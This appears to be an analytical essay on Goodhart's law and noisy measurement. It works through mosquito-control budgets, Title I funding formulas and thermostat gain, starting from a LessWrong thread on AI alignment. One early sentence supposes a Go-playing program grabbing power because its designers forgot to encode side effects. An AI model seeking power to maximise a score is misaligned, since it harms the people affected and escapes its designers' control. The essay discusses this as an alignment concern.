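# Noisy measurement and Goodhart's law: does error take over the goal, or only waste resources?

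## The mosquito example and the claim it was meant to refute

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its connection with the thing it measures once somebody uses it as a target. For example, when schools teach to the test, scores rise without education improving. Every measurement is imperfect, which raises the question of whether ordinary noise is enough to cause this problem or only makes the effort a little less efficient. A short 2022 thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI safety, presented both answers.

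G Gordon Worley III opened the discussion with a pessimistic claim about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. One of Worley's two reasons was that Goodhart's law is "just a fact of any control system" and seems impossible to overcome. A commenter replied with a mathematical model in which a robot maximises a simplified version of somebody's values and drives the few omitted values to their minimum. Worley found the model too narrow, arguing that the problem starts with observation itself and so can arise even when no values are omitted.

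Worley's argument starts with a governor, such as a thermostat, that has to control some quantity X but can act only on a measurement of it, m(X). Real measurements always contain some error, so X = m(X) + ε. Since the governor changes X in response to m(X), the error ε affects X. Worley then applied "the standard reasoning for Goodhart" to conclude that if the governor regulates for long enough, ε "comes to dominate" the value of X. Worley admitted that this was "a bit handwavy" but still thought it true of any attempt to optimise anything. For Worley, the only interesting question left was whether people could keep the error small enough to be happy with the result, by measuring better or optimising less hard.

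The commenter was not persuaded. Suppose an agency wants fewer mosquitoes in the United States and has a noisy estimate of the number in each county. It will overspend in counties that have fewer mosquitoes than estimated, but it will still do approximately the right thing, and mosquito numbers will fall. The commenter saw no sense in which the error dominates here. In the same reply, the commenter said that under extreme pressure the agency might do something worse, such as bribing the surveyors to report low counts and leaving the mosquitoes alone. The commenter treated that as a separate concern and conceded that the robot model did not obviously capture it.

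Worley replied that "error" in the argument covers every source of error, including bribed surveyors. Worley used the word just as broadly when somebody asked where the error term could be in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Worley answered that it was "things we forgot to encode." Such a program might grab power to get better at winning, because its designers had scored wins but forgotten to account for side effects.

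Another commenter later objected that random noise does not lead anyone to bribe surveyors without further assumptions about the noise. As the sensors' error shrinks to zero, the misspent money shrinks with it, but the bribery does not. On this view, sensor noise can do only bounded damage, while bribery can make the error dominate.

The disagreement is partly about what "error" means. If it means every difference between the reported number and the real one, then error grows by definition whenever the reported number improves and the real one does not. Worley's claim becomes hard to refute, but we learn little about noise from it. If "error" means the scatter of honest counts, the mosquito case looks like a refutation, but Worley never restricted the claim to honest counts. There is also a disagreement of substance, because Worley asserted that error comes to dominate any imperfect measure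 under enough pressure. A single kind of error that never dominates would refute that as a general law. Worley could then retreat to the weaker claim that every real measure contains at least some error that does dominate under enough pressure. That may well be true, but it is a claim about surveyors, sensors and institutions, and we can't establish it just by showing that ε is present.

The two sides also had different activities in mind. Worley's governor steers one quantity by repeated correction, whereas the mosquito agency divides a budget among counties. The standard reasoning about Goodhart's law, which Worley borrowed for the last step, is usually about a third activity, picking whichever option scores highest. A result for one of these activities may not hold for the others.

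### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Most people know the law in a rewording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's version is narrower, since it is about what happens to an observed correlation when people start to act on it, and it does not involve random measurement error.

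Scott Garrabrant, in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that at least four different mechanisms go under the one name, and illustrated all four with basketball:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, whose height Garrabrant gives as 6′3″.
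- Extremal Goodhart: at extreme scores the relation between measure and goal differs from the one seen in ordinary cases. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart: measure and goal correlate, but pushing on the measure does not move the goal. Somebody who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- Adversarial Goodhart: other people, with aims of their own, learn what the measure is and turn it to their purposes. Aspiring players lie about their height.

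Garrabrant called the regressional variant by far the most benign, and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the measure and the goal are not exactly the same. When it is the only variant present, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, but it will be less good than it looks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise, which is close to what the mosquito commenter had in mind. So one can restate the dispute as whether regressional Goodhart is ever worse than benign. A later post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, examines the same variant.

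The late commenter classed bribery as extremal Goodhart, but Manheim and Garrabrant's categories suggest otherwise. An agency that bribes its own surveyors changes the measure without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and class it as causal, and their example is a teacher who alters the grades. If a county official instead bribes the surveyors to collect a bonus from the agency, the case is adversarial because the official's aims differ from the agency's. The commenter's label has some basis, since bribery may become worthwhile only under extreme pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant give a clearer extremal case, a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. Nobody has tampered with the gauge, and taking more readings from it would not expose the fault.

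### Goal, measured score and error

The thread's letters are awkward, because X there stands for the true quantity. From here on V is the goal, the true quantity one wants to improve; U is the measured score, the number people actually optimise; and X is the error, the difference between them, whatever its cause:

U = V + X

(Worley's ε is the true value minus the measured one, so the sign flips as well.)

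Let V be the fall in the mosquito population. A county starts with 10 million mosquitoes, and spraying leaves 7 million, so V is 3 million. The surveyors count 6 million, so the measured fall, U, is 4 million and the error, X, is 1 million. Now suppose the agency skips the spraying and bribes the surveyors to report 2 million. Then V is zero and U is 8 million, all of it error.

The equation holds by definition for any two quantities, so it proves nothing without assumptions about X. A common assumption is that X is statistically independent of V, meaning that knowing how good an option is doesn't help predict the error in its score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, adopt it for most of their results. Under independence, the correlation between score and goal is 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the spread (standard deviation) of the error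 divided by the spread of the goal. The correlation is 0.89 when the error's spread is half the goal's, and 0.71 when the two spreads are equal.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it is easy to make it without noticing. It amounts to supposing that the score always contains the whole goal, with a disturbance on top. Take instead a score that has nothing to do with the goal, so that U and V are independent. One can still compute X = U − V, but now

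Cov(X, V) = Cov(U, V) − Var(V) = −Var(V),

so the error runs systematically against the goal and cancels it out of the score. Writing U = V + X does not guarantee that there is any V in U to be found.

### What "dominate" can mean

Neither side of the thread defined the word, and people could mean at least three things by it.

Error may make up most of the winning score even when a wider search improves the real result. Suppose that the best-scoring of ten spraying schemes appears to remove 8 million mosquitoes but really removes 3 million, while the best-scoring of a thousand schemes appears to remove 12 million but really removes 4.5 million. Error accounts for five-eighths of the score in both cases. An agency that believed the 12 million figure would be disappointed, but it would still remove 1.5 million more mosquitoes than if it had searched only ten schemes. Similarly, in feedback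 control, measurement error may account for all of the remaining deviation after a thermostat has warmed a freezing room to within half a degree of its setting.

A more serious reading is that the goal stops improving: the score keeps rising while V stays where it is, so further effort is wasted. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. Their formal test takes the options with the highest scores, such as the top 1%, and checks whether score and goal still correlate within that group. A correlation near zero counts as weak Goodhart. This test does not quite match the idea of a stalled goal. When goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation within the top group falls very slowly towards zero as the group gets smaller, yet the expected goal in their plot climbs steadily. The correlation falls because the scores in a small top group are too close together to predict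 much of the remaining variation in the goal. An agency that wants fewer mosquitoes cares about the expected goal, so the test used below is whether V itself stalls.

The goal may also get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law and identify it by a negative correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top scores. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses "proxy failure" for much the same thing, where true value eventually goes down as somebody maximises the proxy. Neth's example is a small case of the model described in the first reply to Worley. Somebody values happiness x and beauty y equally, so the goal is V = x + y, but can measure only happiness, so the proxy is U = x. Neither quantity can fall below zero, and resources are limited so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ may not exceed 20. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25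 and y = 0, which lowers the goal from 6 to about 4.25.

This example contains no noise. At the start, the score is 3, the goal is 6 and the error is −3. At the end, the score and the goal are both 4.25 and the error is zero. The goal has got worse even though no part of the winning score is error, so the several meanings of "dominate" are not simply degrees of one thing. The damage shows only in the changes. The error rose by 3 while the score rose by 1.25, so the goal fell by 1.75.

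Whether optimisation makes things "worse" also depends on the point of comparison. Neth observes that somebody who starts from x = 2 and y = 2 ends slightly better off, at 4.25 rather than 4. On the way, happiness can rise to 4 before the limit on resources binds, which lifts the goal to 6. The last quarter-point of happiness then requires giving up all of the beauty. Optimisation therefore leaves the goal slightly above its starting value but well below its peak, and somebody who watched only the score would have had no reason to stop at the peak.

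### What to ask about an error

Worley's argument treats ε as a single kind of error. Three properties of an error affect whether it comes to dominate, and in which sense: whether it is redrawn at each measurement or stays fixed, how heavy its tails are, and whether the optimiser can change it.

Fresh error arises anew with each measurement, while fixed error stays with an option or question however often the same measure is applied. Fresh error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. If wind and rain typically throw off a single night's mosquito count in a county by 20%, the average of 100 independent nights is typically off by about 2%. But if the traps stand beside a pond and always catch 20% too many mosquitoes, the average of 100 nights is still 20% too high. Fresh error can also become fixed because of how people use the measure. If an agency traps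 once in June and plans the whole year from that count, the error from that night's weather stays in its plans all year.

The tails of an error's distribution describe its rare large values. They are light if the probability of very large values falls at least as fast as an exponential, and heavy if it falls more slowly. A normal distribution has light tails, and an error beyond six standard deviations is about 1.4 million times rarer than one beyond three. If the probability of an error exceeding x is instead proportional to 1/x³, the tails are heavy, and an error beyond 2x is only eight times rarer than one beyond x, however large x is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's central result is that the severity of Goodhart's law depends on how heavy the error's tails are.

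An error is exploitable if the optimiser can change its size by its own actions. An agency cannot change the weather on trapping night, but it can corrupt the surveyors, and even perfect traps would not prevent that as long as people fill in the forms. Exploiting an error does not require dishonesty. If an agency sprays only around the traps, its counts will collapse even though every surveyor counts truthfully, while the rest of the county has as many mosquitoes as before. The pond-side traps from the earlier example have a fixed error, but that error also becomes exploitable once the agency learns where the traps are and can spray around them.

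## Dividing a budget by noisy counts

How much bad counts cost the mosquito agency depends on what its money buys, which nobody in the thread specified. A simple assumption is that every extra dollar spent in a county kills the same fraction of the mosquitoes still there. If county i starts with Nᵢ mosquitoes and the agency spends sᵢ on it, the number left is

Nᵢ · exp(−k·sᵢ),

where k measures how well the spending works. In the examples below, $1 million halves a county's mosquitoes, so k is about 0.69 per million dollars. The model is only an illustration, but it is definite enough to show what noise does to the result.

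### The best split

Suppose the agency has a budget B for n counties and wants as few mosquitoes as possible in total. One more dollar removes mosquitoes in proportion to the number still in the county. So if one county has more left than another, moving a dollar to it from the emptier county lowers the total. The agency can't improve the split any further once every county has the same number left, R. (This assumes a budget large enough for every county to get some money.) Setting Nᵢ·exp(−k·sᵢ) equal to R and solving for the spending gives

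sᵢ = (ln Nᵢ − ln R) / k.

The spending has to add up to B, which fixes R:

ln R = (average of ln Nᵢ) − k·B/n.

Spending rises with the logarithm of the count, so a county with twice as many mosquitoes as its neighbour gets $1 million more, whether the budget is large or small.

### What the noise costs

Now suppose the agency has only estimates, Mᵢ = Nᵢ·exp(eᵢ). The errors eᵢ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A typical estimate is off by roughly a third when σ = 0.3, and by a factor of about 2.7 when σ = 1. The measured score U is the fall in mosquitoes that the agency would get if its estimates were right, and the goal V is the fall it actually gets.

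To maximise U, the agency leaves what it believes are equal numbers everywhere. It uses the formulas above with Mᵢ in place of Nᵢ and aims to leave some number R′ in each county. The number really left in county i is

Nᵢ · exp(−k·sᵢ) = R′ · Nᵢ/Mᵢ = R′ · exp(−eᵢ).

With many counties, the errors cancel in the average of ln Mᵢ, so R′ is almost the same as R. They do not cancel in the total, because an undercounted county keeps more extra mosquitoes than an equally overcounted county loses. For normally distributed errors, the average of exp(−eᵢ) is exp(σ²/2), so the agency leaves exp(σ²/2) times as many mosquitoes as it would with perfect counts. That is about 5% more for σ = 0.3 and 65% more for σ = 1.

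Suppose two counties each have 1 million mosquitoes, and the agency has $10 million. With correct counts, it spends $5 million in each county and leaves 62,500 mosquitoes in total. If its surveyors instead report twice the true number in county A and half the true number in county B, the agency spends $6 million in A and $4 million in B. That leaves 15,625 mosquitoes in A and 62,500 in B, which is 25% more in total than necessary. With the same errors and a $20 million budget, the agency spends $11 million in A and $9 million in B and leaves about 2,440 mosquitoes. The best split would leave about 1,950, so the total is again 25% higher than necessary.

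The ratio stays the same because a larger budget multiplies both totals by the same factor, and both fall towards zero. To make up for its noisy counts, the agency would need an extra σ²/(2k) per county, whatever its budget. This is about $65,000 for σ = 0.3 and $720,000 for σ = 1. When σ = 1, an agency with $10 million per county wastes about 7% of its budget, and one with $100 million per county wastes less than 1%. If optimisation pressure means a larger budget, the goal keeps improving under pressure, and the commenter who called the agency's behaviour approximately right was correct.

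Worley was also right in one sense, because after the spraying all the remaining differences between counties come from the errors. The number left in county i is R′·exp(−eᵢ), which does not depend on Nᵢ, so the counties with the most mosquitoes left are the ones that the surveyors undercounted most. The number left can still be as small as the budget allows.

Small errors do little harm because, at the best split, an extra dollar would do the same good in every county, so moving a few dollars to the wrong county hardly matters. The loss grows with the square of the error, so halving σ cuts it to about a quarter. An error that all the counties share does no harm. If every trap in the country catches twice as many mosquitoes as it should, all the estimates double and the split does not change.

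The result fails in two situations. The first is when the budget is small, because counties with low counts then get nothing. A very small budget goes entirely to the county with the highest count, which amounts to picking the option that looks best. The second is when surveyors find no mosquitoes in a county that has some. An agency that takes the zero literally spends nothing there, however large its budget. If 1% of the country's mosquitoes live in such counties, that 1% will survive, and progress toward the goal will stall. Normal errors in the logarithm of the count never produce a zero, so the formula for the loss leaves this case out. Counting again every season would eventually reveal most of the false zeros.

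### When raw counts are worse than no counts

Leaving 65% more mosquitoes than necessary is more than a slight inefficiency, and the agency could often do better by ignoring the counts. Suppose the true log counts are also normally distributed across counties, with standard deviation τ. If the agency gives every county the same amount, it leaves exp(τ²/2) times as many mosquitoes as the optimal division would, because it ignores the real differences between counties. Trusting the raw counts is therefore worse than ignoring them whenever σ is larger than τ.

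The agency doesn't have to choose between these extremes. It can use shrinkage, which means pulling each noisy estimate towards the average. Let m be the average log count. The agency replaces ln Mᵢ with

m + w·(ln Mᵢ − m),

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives the raw counts and a weight of 0 gives the equal split. For any weight, the remaining error in the log estimate has variance (1 − w)²τ² + w²σ², and the agency leaves exp(half that variance) times the optimum. The variance is smallest when

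w = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where it equals τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²). This is always below both σ² and τ², so the right amount of shrinkage beats both the raw counts and the equal split.

Take σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, so that the counts are noisy and the counties fairly similar:

| How the agency divides the money | Weight on the log count | Mosquitoes left, relative to the best split | Extra money per county to make up the loss |
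|---|---|---|---|
| By raw counts | 1 | 1.65 | $720,000 |
| Equally | 0 | 1.13 | $180,000 |
| By shrunk counts | 0.2 | 1.11 | $140,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer believing the raw counts. The information in the counts is worth only about $40,000 per county in this example, so an agency that paid more than that for the survey would have been better off without it.

To choose the weight, the agency needs σ and τ. It can estimate σ by counting some counties twice and comparing the results. The variance of the log counts across counties is τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² gives τ². Shrinkage gives too much or too little spraying to counties that really are unusual. If a county has 2.7 times the typical number of mosquitoes and its surveyors count them correctly, a weight of 0.2 still leaves it with about 2.2 times as many as a typical county after the spraying. The agency accepts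 this because, with counts this poor, most counties that look unusual are not.

### How noisy mosquito counts are

If mosquitoes entered a trap independently and at a constant rate, the catches would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A trap that caught nine mosquitoes on average would usually catch about six to twelve. Real catches vary far more, which statisticians call overdispersion. *Evaluation of a protocol for remote identification of mosquito vector species*, which compared ways of collecting mosquitoes in Burkina Faso, describes overdispersion as typical of such data. *Variance partitioning reveals contrasting random effect contributions to the density* covered 3,133 visits to 383 houses in the west of the country. The average catch was 9.2 female malaria mosquitoes per visit, but single catches ranged from 0 to 333.

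Much of that range reflects real differences in mosquito numbers. The average catch in the same study differed about thirtyfold between the lowest and highest parts of the year, and some houses have more mosquitoes than others. The spread of raw counts includes both σ and τ, so it exaggerates the error. Catches from one trap on similar nights give a better idea of σ. *Carbon Dioxide, Odorants, Heat and Visible Cues Affect Wild Mosquito Landing* used catches from the same trap on 20 calm, dry nights to set an expected range of 9 to 17 *Anopheles* and 30 to 56 *Culex* mosquitoes a night, or about 30% either side of the midpoint. On later calm nights, the catch stayed within these limits 207 times out of 214. This is surprisingly steady, since a trap with an average catch of 13 would fall outside the range 9 to 17 by chance alone on about one night in five. Catches will vary more in rain and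 wind, or across traps in many different places.

*'A bite before bed'*, a light-trap study in western Kenya, was planned assuming a standard deviation of 0.8 times the mean. If all of that were lognormal error, σ would be about 0.7, and dividing a budget by single catches would leave 28% more than the optimum. Averaging 16 independent nights would cut the standard deviation to 0.2 times the mean and the excess to about 2%.

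The nights do have to be independent. In *Spatio-temporal optimization of sampling for bluetongue vectors (Culicoides) near grazing livestock*, the average probability that traps wrongly suggested a field had no biting midges was 0.42 with one trap and 0.16 with ten. If each trap missed the midges independently, ten traps would almost never all miss them. But on nights when more than 90% of the traps were empty, adding traps hardly helped, because the night was bad for all of them. Empty mosquito traps are also common. In *Field evaluation of two mosquito traps in Zhejiang Province, China*, 917 of 1,300 observations recorded no mosquito. Many of these zeros may be correct, but an agency that treated every one as correct would risk abandoning places that have mosquitoes.

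Averaging over more nights does not remove other errors. *A comparative assessment of adult mosquito trapping methods to estimate spatial patterns*, from southern Africa, found that the type of trap affected the counts more than its position within a site did. Much of this error would cancel out of the split if every county used the same type, but if each county chooses its own, differences between traps look like differences between counties. Changes in the amount of trapping also distort comparisons. *Forecasting the relative abundance of Aedes vector populations to enhance situational awareness* used trap data from Los Angeles, Maricopa and Miami-Dade counties and from Key West, where trapping effort generally increased from year to year. Anyone who compared raw totals between years would mistake some of the extra trapping for extra mosquitoes.

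Automation can add more error. *Large-scale performance assessment of the BG-Counter 2* compared an automatic counter's counts with the number of mosquitoes actually in the trap. The machine's counts explained only 16% of the variation in the real catch (R² = 0.16). Within single traps, they explained 23% on average and 62% at best. In the shrinkage formula, the ideal weight is the R² between log count and log truth, and raw counts beat an equal split only if that R² exceeds 0.5. If the R² were also 0.16 on the log scale, an agency that divided its budget by raw machine counts would do worse than one that split it equally. The catches in this study were small, about 24 mosquitoes on average, and the counter had been more accurate in earlier studies with larger catches. It also tracked rises and falls at a given trap well enough to be useful for timing.

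The real differences between places are also large. In Maricopa County, Arizona, about 800 traps run every week. *Accounting for spatial variation in weather factors predicts spatial variations* reports that the total catch of one *Culex* species between 2014 and 2016 ranged from 1 to 15,632 per ZIP-code area, with a median of 501 and a mean of 1,088. In the model, the mean divided by the median gives the ratio of what an equal split leaves to the optimum, so if the totals reflected the true numbers, an equal split would leave about 2.2 times the optimum. Even counts with σ = 1 would then be well worth using, because they leave 1.65 times the optimum when used raw and about 1.36 times when shrunk. The true spread is probably smaller, because the totals include counting error and also depend on how many traps each area had.

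A trial in Zambia's Eastern Province tested this kind of targeting. *Leveraging risk maps of malaria vector abundance to guide control efforts* reports that malaria incidence fell when maps of estimated mosquito abundance guided the control work. The nightly catches were overdispersed there too. The trial supports the view that imperfect estimates can still direct money usefully, but it does not show how much better perfect estimates would have done.

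### Why funding cut-offs make small errors expensive

The mosquito agency's spending changes smoothly with its counts, so a small error in a count moves only a little money. Governments often add a cut-off below which a place gets nothing. Title I, the US federal programme that funds schooling for disadvantaged children, has several. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Issues in Allocating Funds by Formula* (2003), a school district needed at least 10 eligible children and a child poverty rate of at least 2% for a basic grant, and at least 6,500 eligible children or a 15% poverty rate for a concentration grant. A district with 10 eligible children that was estimated to have 9 would have lost its whole basic grant because of a 10% error.

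Zaslavsky and Schirm (2002), in *Interactions Between Survey Estimates and Federal Funding Formulas*, simulated what random error does to such a rule. They set the cut-off at a poverty rate of 1 on an arbitrary scale. An area whose estimated rate was above 1 received an amount equal to the estimate, and an area below 1 received nothing. For each combination of true rate and error they drew 20,000 estimates and averaged the payments:

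| Standard deviation of the error | True rate 1.3 | True rate 1.1 | True rate 0.9 | True rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact count) | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The area with a true rate of 1.1 and an error of 0.1 has an estimate below the cut-off about 16% of the time, and it then receives nothing. This lowers its average payment from 1.10 to 0.95. Under a purely proportional formula, errors in either direction would balance and the average would stay at 1.10. The area at 0.9 gains because error sometimes lifts its estimate above the cut-off. As the error grows, average payments rise gradually with need instead of jumping at the cut-off, and an area's chance of getting any money in a given year approaches one half. But needier areas still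 receive more on average at every level of error in the table.

The harm this does depends on the goal. A grant that moves from a district just above the cut-off to one just below it still reaches children with nearly the same needs, so the total benefit may hardly change. But the loss can be serious for a single district. The National Research Council warned that a small district wrongly denied a basic grant might be unable to serve its eligible children.

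A "hold-harmless" rule protects districts from sudden cuts by limiting how far a grant can fall from one year to the next. If the limit is 20%, an overestimate raises the grant at once, but the grant can fall by only 20% the next year, even if the new estimate is accurate. Errors that average zero therefore raise the average grant. In a simulation by Zaslavsky and Schirm with a constant true rate of 1 and an error of 0.25, the average grant was 5.7% too high by the fourth year, when the effect had nearly levelled off. Small areas usually gain the most because their estimates are noisier, and under a fixed budget their gains reduce the grants of other areas.

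A stricter rule can preserve old errors. Congress guaranteed Title I districts 100% of their previous grants for fiscal years 1998 to 2001 while increasing the total only modestly, so the better poverty estimates that had become available shifted little money. In the 2000–2001 school year, 23 districts that had newly qualified for concentration grants received none, because the guarantee to existing recipients had used up the funds.

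### Census error and school funding

The best evidence on the size of such losses also comes from Title I. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed and colleagues (2022) studied how much money goes to the wrong districts because of errors in the Census Bureau's poverty estimates. Nobody knows the true number of poor children in each district, so they simulated it by taking the published count and adding random error of the size suggested by Census Bureau guidance. They then recalculated the grants, and repeated the process 1,000 times. On average across the simulations, districts together lost about $1.06 billion to which the simulated counts would have entitled them. That is very roughly 7% of total Title I funding, which Sojourner and Van Riper put at $15.5 billion in the 2017 fiscal year.

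Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”*, objected to the simulation. If published counts equal the truth plus noise, they must vary more between districts than the true counts do. But the simulation added noise to the published counts, so its simulated "true" counts varied even more. To correct this, they tried two kinds of shrinkage. Shrinking counts towards zero gave almost the same loss as before, $1.060 billion, while shrinking poverty rates towards the average gave $2.385 billion. The second figure is probably higher because, if true rates lie closer to the average than published ones, the formula systematically overpays districts with high published rates.

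The original team called the proposal a valuable improvement in *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (Steed, Acquisti and colleagues, 2023). The higher figure may still be too high. The Census Bureau derives its district figures from county estimates that already come from a statistical model using a form of shrinkage, and shrinking them again may exaggerate the remaining error. The loss could plausibly be anywhere between the two figures. Both figures measure dollars against what the formula prescribes, not how much less children learned.

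The original study was mainly about privacy. The Census Bureau had begun to use differential privacy, which adds random numbers to published statistics so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. Critics feared that this noise would distort funding. In the simulation, fairly strong privacy noise raised the expected loss by less than 5%, from $1.058 billion to $1.109 billion, because the existing error was so large. The squares of independent errors add, so a new error one-third the size of the old one increases the total by only about 5%.

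Privacy noise matters more to small districts. Sojourner and Van Riper compared rough estimates of Title I grants based on ordinary census files with estimates based on files carrying privacy noise. The two differed by 9.0% for the average district, and by a much larger percentage in small ones. This average weights every district equally, so the effect on total dollars could still be modest. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) estimates that some New York districts could receive up to $42,000 less than they should.

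Census error moves a much smaller share of the money when the units are large and the formula is smooth. GAO's *Federal Assistance*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, recalculated grants to states using estimates of how many people the 2000 census had missed or counted twice. The correction would have moved 0.23% of federal Medicaid funds, or $368 million, between states in 2004. State populations are far easier to count than the poor children of a small school district. The federal share of a state's Medicaid costs also cannot fall below 50%. Eleven rich states were at that floor in 2002, and a small error in the population count doesn't change the federal share for a state where the formula would otherwise give well under 50%.

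Averaging several years of data is the obvious way to reduce the part of the error that is new each year, and Steed and Acquisti recommended it in an interview for Nextgov's *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022). An equally weighted three-year average of independent estimates cuts the variance to a third. Zaslavsky and Schirm calculated that giving each of the three years 0.7 times the weight of the next cuts it to 36%, which is almost as good and responds faster when poverty changes. Averaging also weakens the upward push from hold-harmless rules, because consecutive averages share most of their data and rarely change sharply. However, a district where poverty is rising quickly gets too little money until the average catches up. Three years may also not be enough. Congress required three-year averages for the State Children's Health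 Insurance Program, but the state estimates still varied so much that it added a hold-harmless rule.

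## Steering a quantity with a noisy sensor

Dividing a budget takes one decision, but Worley's governor makes thousands, and each adds a little error to the quantity the governor controls. If these errors accumulated, they would eventually dominate that quantity.

A simplified thermostat is enough to check this. Let x(t) be the difference between the room's temperature and the target at step t. The sensor reads x(t) + n(t), where n(t) is fresh error with mean zero and standard deviation σ_n. At each step the thermostat removes a fraction g of the deviation it reads, and this fraction is called the gain. Meanwhile, open doors and changing weather shift the temperature by w(t), a random disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation σ_w. Altogether,

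x(t+1) = x(t) − g·(x(t) + n(t)) + w(t).

The goal is to keep x near zero, the reading x + n is the measured score, and n is the error.

### Why fresh noise does not pile up

Collecting terms gives

x(t+1) = (1 − g)·x(t) − g·n(t) + w(t).

The error and the disturbance are new at each step, so the three terms on the right are independent and their variances add. Once the room has settled down, the variance of x is the same before and after each step. Calling it s,

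s = (1 − g)²·s + g²σ_n² + σ_w².

Since 1 − (1 − g)² equals g(2 − g), this gives

s = (g²σ_n² + σ_w²) / (g(2 − g)).

The result does not depend on time. Without disturbances, s is gσ_n²/(2 − g), which is about 0.05σ_n² at a gain of 0.1. If the sensor is typically off by 1°C, the room is typically off by 0.23°C, so the room is usually closer to the target than a single reading is to the true temperature.

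Errors from noise do not accumulate, because each correction acts on the current temperature, which includes the effects of all earlier mistakes. At a gain of 0.1, a reading that is 1° too high makes the room 0.1° too cold. Each later correction removes, on average, a tenth of what remains of that mistake, so less than a tenth of it is left after 22 steps. The effect of the starting temperature fades in the same way. A room that starts 10° too cold is on average 0.05° too cold after 50 steps, and running the thermostat for another million steps makes its control of the temperature neither more nor less accurate.

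A high gain is more dangerous. The table gives the variance of the room's temperature as a multiple of σ_n², first without disturbances and then with disturbances half as large as the sensor's errors:

| Gain | No disturbances | σ_w = 0.5σ_n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.37 |
| 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 1.9 | 19.0 | 20.3 |
| 2 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

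At a gain of 1, the thermostat corrects the whole of each reading, so without disturbances the room's deviation from the target is as large as the sensor's error. Above 1, it overshoots. A gain of 1.5 turns a deviation of 1° into one of 0.5° on the other side of the target and adds 1.5 times the sensor's error. At 2, each correction reverses the deviation without shrinking it, so the effect of the noise from each step never fades. Above 2, deviations grow exponentially, even with a perfect sensor, once a disturbance such as an open door changes the temperature.

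Delay makes overcorrection easier. If the thermostat acts on the previous step's reading instead of the current one, the gain at which control breaks down falls from 2 to 1. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) gives a similar limit for a controller that acts continuously, where the highest safe gain is roughly one divided by the delay. So Worley is right if optimisation pressure means the strength of each correction, because strong enough corrections let error take over. But Worley wrote about regulating for long enough, which does no harm with fresh noise and a moderate gain.

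### The best gain

Without disturbances, a lower gain always gives a better final result but takes longer to reach it. With disturbances, a thermostat that corrects too little lets them accumulate. If it makes no corrections, the variance of the temperature rises by σ_w² at every step. So in the long run, even a very noisy sensor is better than none, as long as the gain stays between 0 and 2.

Setting the derivative of s with respect to g to zero shows where the best gain lies:

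g² = (σ_w²/σ_n²)·(1 − g).

When disturbances and sensor errors are equally large, the best gain is 0.62. It falls to about 0.10 when the disturbances are a tenth as large as the sensor errors, and rises to 0.99 when they are ten times as large.

The Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering, makes this trade-off automatically. Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, introduced it as a way to estimate the state of a system from noisy measurements, updating the estimate with each new reading. For the thermostat, the filter multiplies each reading by

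s / (s + σ_n²),

where s is the variance of the temperature just before the reading. This is the shrinkage formula from the mosquito budget, with the variance of the room in place of the variance between counties. The thermostat then corrects the whole of the shrunken reading, which amounts to correcting the raw reading with the best gain.

Central banks face the same trade-off. The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates partly in response to inflation and the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Official figures for both contain errors, and statisticians often revise them months or years later. Orphanides (1998), in *Monetary Policy Evaluation With Noisy Information*, studied rules that raise the real interest rate by γ for each point of excess inflation and by δ for each point of the output gap. Under these rules, an error in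 the inflation figure shifts the real rate by 1 + γ times its size, and an error in the output gap shifts it by δ times its size, so raising γ or δ to respond more strongly to the economy also amplifies the effect of errors.

Orphanides simulated such rules in a small model of the US economy, using the actual errors in policymakers' data. The rules that worked best with perfect data responded strongly, but with realistic data they did worse than the US economy actually did in the 1980s and early 1990s. The best rules for noisy data responded more weakly and could still stabilise the economy somewhat. The model is deliberately simple, so the best strength of response may differ in the real economy.

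The formula for the best gain also helps identify what is true in Worley's claim. Immediately after a correction at the best gain, sensor noise accounts for 1/(2 − g) of the variance, which is always more than half. By the next reading, a new disturbance has reduced that share to (1 − g)/(2 − g), which is always less than half. With disturbances half as large as the sensor's errors, the two shares are 62% and 38%. At a gain of 1, sensor noise accounts for all the variance immediately after a correction.

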